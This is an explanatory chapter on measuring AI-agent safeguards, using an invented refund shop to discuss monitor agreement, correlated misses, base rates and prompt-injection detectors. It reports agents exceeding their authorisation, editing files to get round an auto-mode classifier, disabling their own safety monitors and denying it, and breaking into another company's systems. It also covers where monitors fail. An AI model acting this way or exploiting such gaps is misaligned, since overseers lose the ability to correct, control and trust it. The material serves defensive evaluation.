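The 17% that Ji and colleagues describe as a rate on production traffic comes from only 52 actions. Anthropic selected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Sampling error alone could put the true rate for refused or flagged actions between about 9% and 30%, which is still far below 81%.

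Part of the gap comes from actions that never reached the classifier. The stress-test counts in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* imply that 51 of the 115 misses were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited a file to get the same effect.

The rest of the gap is probably due to the tasks. Even among the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Changing the threshold would normally reduce one kind of error and increase the other, but here both rates were much higher than in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had warned in its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji and colleagues likewise attribute the difference to a different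 workload and do not claim that Anthropic's figure is wrong.

A gate's miss rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks, just as the shop's overall refund rate depends on its mix of requests. Suppose a gate misses 17% of clear dangerous actions and 81% of ambiguous ones. If 10% of the dangerous actions are ambiguous, it misses 23% overall, and if half are, it misses 49%. An owner who measured the gate during a trial with clear requests could later see its miss rate double even though the gate hadn't changed.

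The gate can also change. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The stress test dates from April 2026, before Anthropic announced this work, so a repeat might give a lower figure. An organisation that relies on a gate should test it on the kinds of task its agents do, and retest whenever the gate or the mix of tasks changes.

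### Approval rates when reviewers are tired

People can also become less careful over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, done by 400 repeat reviewers. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last.

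This could mean that reviewers were paying less attention, or that the agents' code had improved and needed fewer comments. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues think it more likely that reviewers had got used to approving agents' work, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality and cannot rule out a real improvement.

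Response time is not a reliable sign of attention either. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in a queue, while comments became rarer. For the refund shop, the time between opening a request and deciding it would be more useful than the time since the agent sent it.

Even an attentive reviewer may approve a dangerous action if the request does not show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a short command that looks routine but runs whatever code a script contains. The shop's staff need to see the amount, the recipient and what the customer originally paid before approving a request.

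An approval rate does not show whether staff review requests carefully, because it also depends on how many requests deserve refusal. Suppose staff approve 97 of an agent's 100 escalations. If only three requests were bad and staff refused all three, the review worked perfectly. If 20 were bad and staff refused only three of them, the review missed the other 17. For the same reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval should not by itself count as evidence that a user wants the system to approve such requests automatically.

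The rate is still useful for showing how often requests are refused, and a sudden change in it should be explained. To find out whether staff notice bad requests, the shop needs a second reviewer to check a random sample of the approvals. If 17 of the 97 approvals were wrong, a sample of 20 would include at least one wrong approval about 99% of the time. The second reviewer should not have just worked through the same queue.

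The shop can also plant bad requests, as it does to test its monitors, and make sure that no money moves if staff approve them. It should spread these requests across the working day because, if its staff behave like Anthropic's testers, their catch rate could be three times as high at nine in the morning as after 50 requests.

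## Disagreement between monitors and use of fallbacks

The refund shop relies on its staff, two monitors, and the web form as a fallback. A session ends in the form if both monitors flag it or a tool stops responding. The shop can count how often the monitors disagree and how often sessions end in the form.

Both counts can change while the agent behaves as before. If somebody lowers monitor A's threshold, A will flag sessions it would previously have passed and disagree with monitor B more often. If the payment provider's servers are slow, more sessions will end in the form. A change in either count is therefore mainly evidence about the safeguards, and the shop should check them before concluding that the agent has changed.

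### Four possible outcomes

Two monitors divide sessions into four groups. In each cell below, the number before the arrow is the count expected in 2,000 sessions at the trial's rates, and the number after it comes from an invented week twelve.

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 → 2 | 15 → 23 |
| A passes | 10 → 2 | 1,965 → 1,973 |

The "only A flags" cell grew by about half, probably because B has stopped catching things that it used to catch. B's total fell from 20 sessions to 4, and if its true rate had not changed, a total that low would occur in only about one week in 59,000. New agent behaviour that only A can detect would also make the cell grow, but it would probably have raised A's total, which was 25 both times.

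The other cells therefore help to explain why "only A flags" is growing.

| Explanation | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| B catches less | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| A flags more readily | Rises slightly | Rises | Falls slightly |
| The agent does something new that only A detects | Same | Rises | Same |

If "only B flags" grows instead, the same table applies with A and B exchanged.

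Weekly counts are often too small to show whether a monitor has become stricter or the agent has changed. The shop can find out by rerunning both monitors on stored trial sessions. If A flags more of them than before, A has changed. Staff should also read the sessions that only A flagged. If most are harmless, A is raising false alarms, and if most contain wrong refunds, B is missing them.

The same comparison works for a monitor and a group of people. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, a newsletter article, describes a system that reviewed tens of millions of sessions by OpenAI's internal coding agents. The monitor caught every incident that staff had reported, and others they had not. This is a good result, but the comparison could not reveal incidents that both the monitor and the staff missed.

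### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

Raw agreement is the share of sessions on which both monitors reach the same verdict:

raw agreement = (both flag + neither flags) / all sessions

The two monitors agree on 98.75% of sessions both at the trial's rates and in week twelve, although monitor B's flags fell by 80%. Nearly all sessions are harmless and both monitors pass them, so those sessions determine the agreement rate.

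Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each monitor flagged sessions at random, at its own usual rate. If A flags a share *a* of sessions and B flags a share *b*, chance agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). At the trial's rates of 1.25% and 1%, it is 97.8%, so the observed agreement of 98.75% is only about one percentage point higher than chance.

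Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement as 2*m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average of *a* and *b*. The reasoning is that raters guess only on hard cases, and a very lopsided split between the two verdicts suggests that few cases were hard. With this calculation, chance agreement for the shop's monitors is only about 2%.

| | Trial's rates | Week twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 98.75% | 98.75% |
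| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| AC1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Only kappa responds to B's failure, but it is unstable when flags are rare. If B had passed three of the ten sessions that both monitors flagged, kappa would have dropped from 0.44 to 0.33. The shop should therefore keep the four counts next to any summary figure.

### The Authorization Drift study

Kappa and AC1 differ even more widely in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, a November 2026 study of whether agents exceed their authorisation when nobody is attacking them. Each of its 648 simulated tasks is meant to have a permitted route to completion and a tempting forbidden shortcut. In one task, a user asks for a scheduling poll, a link to share, and the winning time once four people have voted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this, but it also sent out calendar invitations and saved a summary, because the tools' replies made it seem that these steps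 still had to be done.

A rule detected the drift by comparing each tool call with a list of forbidden calls for that task. A language model judged separately whether the agent had completed the task. The study covered 13 models and 25,207 sessions, and the table shows five of the models.

| Model | Task completed | Drift | Completed without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
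| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Models that completed more tasks generally drifted more. Drift was rarely necessary, since at least one session finished without it on 86% of the tasks analysed. The most common violation was reading more data than the task required, usually in the first half of a session.

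A low drift rate can also mean that an agent is doing very little. When the researchers made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B plan its steps before carrying them out, its drift rate fell from 61% to 8%, but it completed only 24% of its tasks. An operator who tracked only drift would have seen the improvement and missed the low completion rate.

The rates do not describe ordinary use, because an automatic check accepted a task only if at least two of eight test sessions drifted. Tasks that kept failing the check went to human review. A human auditor found that the permitted route worked in only 14 of 20 sampled tasks, so some agents may have had no good alternative to the shortcut.

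The agreement figures come from a follow-up exercise in which three language models read 600 sessions that contained drift and judged whether the first violation had helped with the task. The rule had already identified the drift, so the judges' agreement does not affect the drift rates. By majority vote, the violation had helped in 97.4% of cases. Raw agreement was 92.4%, kappa was 0.045 and AC1 was 0.921.

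Kappa and AC1 differ because they estimate chance agreement differently. The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 92% for kappa and about 4% for AC1. Two judges who each answered "yes" at random in 96% of cases would agree about 92% of the time, so the observed agreement of 92.4% is barely better than chance by kappa's estimate. AC1's estimate is much lower because it is based on the assumption that such a high share of "yes" answers indicates easy cases.

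Both figures are correct. They show that the judges tended to give the same answer, but they provide almost no evidence that the judges could recognise an exception, because when one judge found one, another agreed less than one time in ten. The study calls the exercise exploratory and reports no comparison with human judgements. A better test would include many violations known not to help. The shop can test its monitors the same way, using sessions in which half the refunds are wrong.

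### Monitors that miss the same things

Two copies of the same monitor would agree on every session and score 1 on all three measures, but the second copy would add no protection. High agreement therefore gives little reassurance if the monitors share a model or read the same inputs.

Engineers who build backup systems met this problem long before language models. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) cites work from 2001 showing that the reliability of a system with backups depends on how often its parts fail together, not on how reliable each part is. For the shop, suppose again that each monitor misses 10% of bad refunds, but that their misses have a correlation of *r*. The share that both miss is

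0.10 × 0.10 + *r* × 0.10 × 0.90

| Correlation of misses | Bad refunds that both monitors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.11 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 10% |

A correlation of 0.11 is enough to reach the 2% limit that the shop set for planted refunds.

Buying the monitors from two companies helps, but less than one might expect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But it treats a different vendor's name as weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes start from the same base model. It recommends measuring the correlation between failures and remeasuring it after every model update.

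*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one leaderboard dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This figure does not apply to monitors that can only flag or pass, because two such monitors that are both wrong about a session must give the same verdict. The paper also found that errors were more correlated between models from the same provider or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. Using the two most accurate models as monitors may therefore provide less independence than using a weaker pair.

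Shared inputs can undermine even very different monitors. Many monitors read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying it takes "very seriously" a decrease in its ability to monitor GPT-6 Astra. If monitoring gets similarly harder with later models, the company expects to lose much of its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour with its current systems. Monitors that depend on the chain of thought would all become less reliable, but they might still agree with each other. Written rules can cause the same problem. If the shop gives both monitors an out-of-date refund policy, both will pass the same wrong refunds.

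The shop's monthly test with planted refunds is a better guide to its monitors' independence than how often they disagree, because the test counts joint misses directly. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) cites an older finding that measures like the disagreement rate have only a weak and inconsistent relationship with the accuracy of a group of classifiers. Disagreement can also stay level while one monitor gets much worse. In week twelve, the two monitors disagreed on 25 sessions, the same number as the trial's rates predict.

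### A random sample of unflagged sessions

Planted refunds cover only mistakes that somebody thought of. To find other mistakes, the shop has to check sessions that neither monitor flagged.

Statisticians can estimate how many bad refunds both monitors missed without reading any of those sessions. Suppose staff confirm 14 bad refunds in a week, of which both monitors flagged eight, only A flagged four and only B flagged two. If the monitors' misses are unrelated, the expected number that both missed is 4 × 2 / 8, or one. But the shop is trying to check whether the misses are unrelated. If the monitors tend to miss the same refunds, the true number would be higher.

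Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions doesn't require that assumption. The share of bad refunds staff find in the sample estimates the share among all unflagged sessions.

Sampling is especially important when monitors run one after another. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and takes little compute, checks everything. A language model then checks only what the probe flags, so the "only the language model flags" cell is always empty, even if the probe misses a great deal.

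OpenAI's first layer of monitoring also consists of probes. According to NDTV Profit, the company sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag to further review. The next reviewer is an AI model, so the sample can reveal only the misses that model recognises. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI*, the company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much its monitoring misses in open-ended real use.

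If the shop reviewed 5% of its 1,965 unflagged sessions each week, it would review about 98 a week and reach 500 in just over five weeks. If staff found no bad refunds in those 500, the shop's method for wrong-account refunds would give a 95% upper bound on the miss rate of about 3/500, or 0.6%.

An upper bound of 0.6% on 1,965 unflagged sessions a week still allows for about 12 missed bad refunds. If the monitors correctly flag 14 a week, their recall could be as low as 54%. So the shop can say that fewer than one in 160 unflagged sessions is bad, but not yet that its monitors catch well over half of bad refunds. To lower the bound to 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 reviews with no misses, which would take more than seven months at this pace. A single miss among the 500 would raise the bound to about 0.9%.

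If the reviewers notice only 80% of the bad refunds they see, the bound rises from 0.6% to 0.75%. The shop can make better use of their time by reviewing a larger share of large refunds, as long as it weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If it reviews 20% of refunds above $100 and 2% of the others, each miss found represents five sessions in the first group and fifty in the second.

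### When the alerts stop

If monitors log only alerts, a week with no entries may mean that the agent behaved well or that a monitor crashed. Each monitor should therefore record a verdict for every session, including "pass", so that operators can notice when one is missing.

A lack of alerts is stronger evidence of a fault when a monitor normally raises them often. At the trial's rate, B flags about 20 sessions a week, or just under three a day. A day without a flag has about a 6% chance, so one will occur every few weeks. Three such days in a row have only a 0.02% chance, so somebody should check whether B is still running. A monitor that flags one session a week would have no alerts in 37% of weeks, so a week without alerts is weak evidence of a fault. To test such a monitor, the shop can submit a planted bad refund every day and treat a missing alert as a fault.

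A monitor may raise no alerts because an agent has interfered with it. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that two of the company's agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs in October 2026, and that one of them then denied it. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. One of the changes affected alerts meant for the security team, so the team would have received fewer alerts just when there was more to report. An agent should not be able to change the settings of its own monitors, and the system that checks for missing alerts should run somewhere the agent cannot reach.

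A monitor may also never have covered the activity. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack began in internal cybersecurity tests for which OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors, according to Diario TI. Outside researchers later estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, CNA reports. For the remaining 6% to 25%, a lack of alerts is not evidence that the agents behaved as approved.

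Monitors can also raise alerts that reach no one. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has too many false alarms to page staff around the clock for every alert. Only alerts from its most advanced training runs can page staff at night. OpenAI pages staff about most other activity only during working hours, and it has switched off pages for its internal coding agents. The shop should therefore keep separate counts of the alerts its monitors raise and the alerts a person opens.

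### Kinds of fallback

The idea of switching to a safer mode comes from control engineering. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for software that controls machines. A complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions, and a simple one, which engineers can check thoroughly, stands by. A third component tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the machine back to safety.

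The design works only if engineers understand the fallback better than the component it replaces, and if the switch happens early enough. Fallbacks for AI agents often meet neither condition. A second language model is no easier to verify than the first, and switching after the agent has paid a refund does not recover the money.

| Fallback | Refund agent | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | A different model finishes the session | The shop has tested it less with these tools |
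| Read-only mode | The agent can look up orders but not pay | It promises refunds that nobody pays |
| A person | Staff process the web form | Staff hurry when too many forms arrive |
| Stopping | The session ends | The agent has paid, but the customer gets no email |
| Letting actions through unchecked | A refund goes ahead when a monitor does not answer in time | Nothing catches a bad refund |

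Companies have sent flagged requests to both more and less capable models. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a slower reasoning model. That month, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 with filters for dangerous weapons content. If the filters interrupted a conversation, the user could continue it with the older Sonnet 4, which Anthropic considered less risky in that area.

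A pause can apply to one conversation or to a whole system. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's monitoring of outside customers can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, where the product supports it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after observing, during limited internal use, kinds of failure that its earlier tests had not captured. It restored limited access after it had written new tests, begun to monitor whole sessions and given users more control.

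Letting actions through unchecked is the easiest fallback to overlook, because the customer notices nothing and the session looks normal in most logs. It is sometimes reasonable for low-risk actions. If monitor A is down for a minute, the shop might let order lookups continue, since they change nothing, but hold every refund until A is back. The log should mark each unchecked action as a fallback, or the shop will count it as approved by the monitor.

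### How fallback use changes the total risk

If *f* is the share of sessions that end in the fallback, then

total risk = (1 − *f*) × normal risk + *f* × fallback risk

Suppose that 0.1% of sessions the agent completes normally lead to a costly mistake, compared with 2% of those that end in the web form. In the trial, both monitors flagged ten sessions in every 2,000, and these went to the form, so *f* was 0.5%. Then the payment provider has problems for a month, and *f* rises to 6%.

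| | *f* = 0.5% | *f* = 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the form, out of 2,000 | 10 | 120 |
| Risk from normal sessions | 0.0995% | 0.094% |
| Risk from the form | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Total risk | 0.11% | 0.21% |

The total risk nearly doubles, although neither the agent nor the form has become worse. The form's share of the total rises from 9% to 56%. An owner who watched only the agent's sessions would see the risk from them fall slightly. The shop's threshold of 3% for the form corresponds to a total risk of about 0.16%.

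The two risks may not stay constant while *f* changes. Staff who handled ten forms a week may make more mistakes with 120. If their error rate doubled to 4%, the total would be 0.33%. But the trial's forms all came from sessions that both monitors had flagged, which were probably harder than average. Routine refunds that reach staff because a server is slow may be easier, so 2% may be too high for them.

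A fall in *f* needs explaining too. In week twelve, both monitors flagged only two sessions, so *f* dropped to 0.1%. With the old risks, the formula gives a total of 0.10%, a small improvement. But B's failure kept sessions with the agent that would previously have gone to staff, so the normal risk has probably risen, and the shop can't still assume it is 0.1%.

The fallback's own risk is hard to measure because the shop seldom uses it. If 2% of forms led to a costly mistake, ten forms a week for nine weeks would contain about two such mistakes, with a 16% chance of none. The shop can learn more by sending some planted requests through the form each week, with no money at stake. This also gives the staff practice before a bad month.

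## Why most alerts are false when failures are rare

Suppose a new detector for the refund shop flags 80% of sessions with a bad refund and only 5% of harmless ones. If 1% of sessions contain a bad refund, a week of 2,000 sessions has 20 of them, and the detector catches 16. But it also flags 99 of the 1,980 harmless sessions, so 86% of its 115 alerts are false.

The share of alerts that are real is the detector's precision. It depends on recall (the share of bad sessions that the detector flags), the false-positive rate (the share of harmless sessions that it flags) and the base rate (the share of all sessions that are bad):

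precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

For the shop, this is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or 14%.

The argument comes from computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The paper then considers a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alerts would be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be correct.

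Recall matters much less than the false-positive rate. Lowering recall from 100% to 70% reduces the share of alerts that are correct only from two-thirds to 58%. An alert multiplies the odds that a session is bad by recall divided by the false-positive rate. For the shop's new detector, the multiplier is 16, which raises the odds from 1:99 to 16:99. Perfect recall would raise the multiplier to 20, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 32.

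### Tests with too many attacks

Published tests of agent detectors usually contain far more attacks than an operator would see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets. None of the eleven varied that share, and six did not test on data from a second source. *TRACEAEGIS*, *Trajectory Guard*, *TrajAD* and Zavrak's study of tool arguments are among them.

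Precision falls sharply when attacks are rare. In Zavrak's main dataset, where 86% of sessions were attacked, a detector with a recall of 92.7% and a false-positive rate of 7.1% would have a precision of 99%. If 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision would be 21%.

Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests to find out what a good test score implies about alerts when attacks are rare, what happens when an agent uses tools the detector has not seen, and whether a detector trained on one benchmark works on another. The attacks were prompt injections, in which somebody plants an instruction in text that a tool returns, such as an email, and the agent follows it. The detectors scored each session after it ended.

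The data came from two benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 sessions written by a language model, covering email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. AgentDojo supplied recorded runs by five models, with 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 harmless ones.

The table gives results on AgentDrift. For the first four detectors, the researchers set the threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. With AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta, a language model checks whether each action pursues a goal the user did not set. AlignmentCheck has its own rule for raising an alert, and the researchers tested it with two models.

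| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Ten features, such as session length | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tools | The same features, and how often the agent called each tool | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence | The same features, and the order of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
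| Text | All the words in the session | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | The user's request and the agent's calls | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The user's request and the agent's calls | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

In the second row, 2% of 1,000 sessions are attacked, so 20 are hijacked, and the detector flags about 15 of them. It also flags 19.2% of the 980 harmless sessions, or about 188. Staff receive about 203 alerts, with roughly 12 false ones for each real one. The next table changes only the attack rate.

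| Attack rate | Real alerts per 1,000 sessions | False alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 386 | 96 | 80% |
| 10% | 77 | 173 | 31% |
| 2% | 15 | 188 | 7.6% |
| 1% | 8 | 190 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 192 | 0.4% |

The detector's AUROC is 0.879 in every row because AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks hijacked sessions above harmless ones. It does not depend on the base rate or the threshold, so it cannot show how many alerts will be false. Many of the eleven evaluations report F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 does change with the base rate, falling from 0.79 at a 50% attack rate to 0.14 at 2%, so an F1 score from a balanced test is a poor guide to live use. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) avoid F1 for this reason in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*.

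A monitor with a high AUROC can even miss every failure at the threshold an operator needs. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor that reads a model's internal activations. It had an AUROC of 0.922, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases with a successful attack. Gao had planned on 40 such cases, and each case combined ten attempts at one task, so the result is more a warning about AUROC than an estimate for live agents.

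False alarms also add up over a session, as false denials do. In Gao's example, ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. When the shop applies the formula to whole sessions, it has to use the 40% figure. At a 1% base rate, precision would then be only 2.5%, even with perfect recall.

AgentDrift's generator used a separate template for each category of session, and the text detector learned the templates, so its perfect score does not show that the problem is solved. The token "2026", for instance, appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions and 5% of attacked ones, but a live attacker would have no reason to leave out the year.

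### Harmless but unusual sessions

About a quarter of the harmless test sessions in AgentDrift are "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. The behaviour-and-tools detector flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of the ordinary harmless sessions. Its precision at a 2% attack rate therefore depends on what share of the harmless sessions are hard negatives.

| Harmless sessions in the mix | Precision |
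|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.7% |
| 73% ordinary, 27% hard | 7.6% |
| Hard only | 3.9% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of three, about as much as if the attack rate had changed from 3% to 1%. Anomaly detectors are especially prone to this because they flag unusual sessions. After a product recall, for example, the refund shop might see many customers returning several items at once. Precision would then fall even though the detector and the number of bad refunds had stayed the same.

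The same detector also flagged 21.8% of failed attacks. Those alerts count as false if the owner is looking only for successful hijacks, but the shop would probably want to know about the attempts. Anyone reporting precision should state how they counted failed attacks, along with the base rate and the mix of harmless sessions.

### Tools the detector has not seen

Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls that go to tools the detector saw in training. If the refund shop replaced its order lookup with a new tool under another name, 48% of week nine's calls would go to a tool the detector had not seen, and coverage would be 52%.

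To test the effect, the researchers hid a growing share of AgentDrift's 103 tool names. The sequence detector ranked sessions best and the behaviour detector worst when every name was visible, but the order reversed when all were hidden. The sequence detector's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and the behaviour-and-tools detector's from 0.879 to 0.787, while the behaviour detector, which ignores tool names, stayed at 0.830. The rankings crossed somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage.

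The sequence detector's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, mostly because of a gap in its training. The detector represents every unknown tool with the same code, but its training sessions contained no unknown tools, so it never learned how to treat that code. At a 2% attack rate, no more than 2.7% of its alerts would be real attacks, even if it detected every attack.

An easy remedy is to replace a random 20% of tool names in the training data with the unknown code. This kept the false-positive rate between 5.3% and 7.0% at every level of coverage, but the ranking still got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.943 to 0.794. New tasks that used familiar tools caused no measurable loss.

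AgentDrift is an extreme case because its five domains share no tools. A similar test on AgentDojo's recorded runs did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the two simpler detectors. An owner should still calculate tool coverage after each update, since this takes only a count from the log, and check the alert rate if coverage has dropped.

### From one benchmark to another

All the detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs scored 0.74 to 0.996 when the researchers trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo's attacks are not unusually hard to detect. But the best of those scores came partly from another shortcut. Five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless ones, so a detector could succeed by recognising them.

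AlignmentCheck, which the researchers trained on neither benchmark, reached 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. It does not read the tools' replies, where the planted text appears, so it could not rely on the phrases. But Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have inflated the result.

Even so, most of the detector's alerts would be false at a 2% attack rate. With Llama, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones, for a precision of 9.6%. With Claude, the false-positive rate was 3.8% and precision was 32%, but only about 15 harmless sessions were flagged, and the uncertainty interval for precision runs from 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, the Claude version's precision was 5.4%. Either figure may not apply to a shop's own agent, so the shop has to measure the false-positive rate on its own sessions. Attackers can also learn to evade detectors, which would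 reduce recall below any figure from a fixed test.

### A threshold that staff can keep up with

The number of alerts that staff can review properly is a better starting point for choosing a threshold than the target recall or precision that owners often use. Suppose the shop's new detector has three possible settings.

| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts per week | Bad refunds flagged | Precision |
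|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 20% | 415 | 19 | 5% |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | 115 | 16 | 14% |
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 30 | 10 | 34% |

If staff can review 40 alerts a week, they will find ten bad refunds at the strict setting. At the medium setting, they could open only 40 of the 115 alerts and would find five or six bad refunds if they chose at random. Staff can therefore find fewer failures with a more sensitive detector. Reviewing the highest scores first would avoid most of this loss, but only if the detector gives graded scores.

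Tired reviewers make the problem worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a set number of requests. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer received every action, and 42% got through when the reviewer received 64% of all actions. This pattern follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed and did not test on people, but it agrees with the decline among Anthropic's testers.

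To set the threshold, the shop can score its 20,000 trial sessions. Forty alerts in 2,000 sessions is 2%, so it would choose the score that 2% of the trial sessions, or 400, exceeded. Gao calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident of keeping false alarms below 5%, and 299 for a limit of 1%. The same calculation gave the shop's bound on wrong-account refunds. One of Gao's tests had only 23 cases, too few to set a valid threshold even for a 10% limit.

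A limit on false alarms can also stop a detector from raising any alerts. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of early warnings that an agent is about to fail, 25 of 48 runs raised no alerts when false alarms were limited to 10%. The detectors gave their highest risk level to so many successful sessions that alerting even at that level would have exceeded the limit. After choosing a threshold, the shop should therefore plant bad refunds and measure what share the detector still catches.

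### When a second check helps

Suppose the shop's first detector, at its medium setting, reads only the conversation, and a second check compares each refund it flags with the warehouse's records. This check flags 90% of bad refunds and 10% of harmless ones, and its errors are unrelated to the first detector's.

| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 20 | 1,980 | – |
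| Flagged by the detector | 16 | 99 | 14% |
| Flagged by both | 14.4 | 9.9 | 59% |

The second check raises precision from 14% to 59% and reduces the alerts staff open from 115 a week to about 24, but recall falls from 80% to 72%. It multiplies the odds that an alert is true by nine, from 16:99 to 144:99.

That multiplier assumes that the two checks raise false alarms independently. If unusual but harmless sessions trigger both checks, the second might flag 60% of the first detector's false alarms instead of 10%. About 59 false alerts would then remain, and precision would be only 20%. The shop can measure this overlap by running both checks on a sample of sessions that staff have confirmed as harmless and counting how often both raise an alert. Testing with planted bad refunds would show how often both checks miss a failure, but not how often both raise a false alarm.

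Running AlignmentCheck with two different models and requiring both to flag a session improves precision less when the models make the same errors. On AgentDojo, at a 2% attack rate, this would raise precision to about 71% if the Llama and Claude versions made unrelated errors. If Llama also flagged everything that Claude did, precision would stay at Claude's 32%. Abbasi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.69 between the two versions, so their verdicts overlap a lot. The kappa doesn't show how often they make the same errors, because two good detectors also agree when both are right.

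According to gu-log (2026), a technology blog, the first stage of Claude Code's auto mode wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones. The full system, which adds a second stage, wrongly flags only 0.4% of harmless actions but misses 17% of overeager ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, adding the second stage would raise the share of alerts that are correct from about 1% to 17%.

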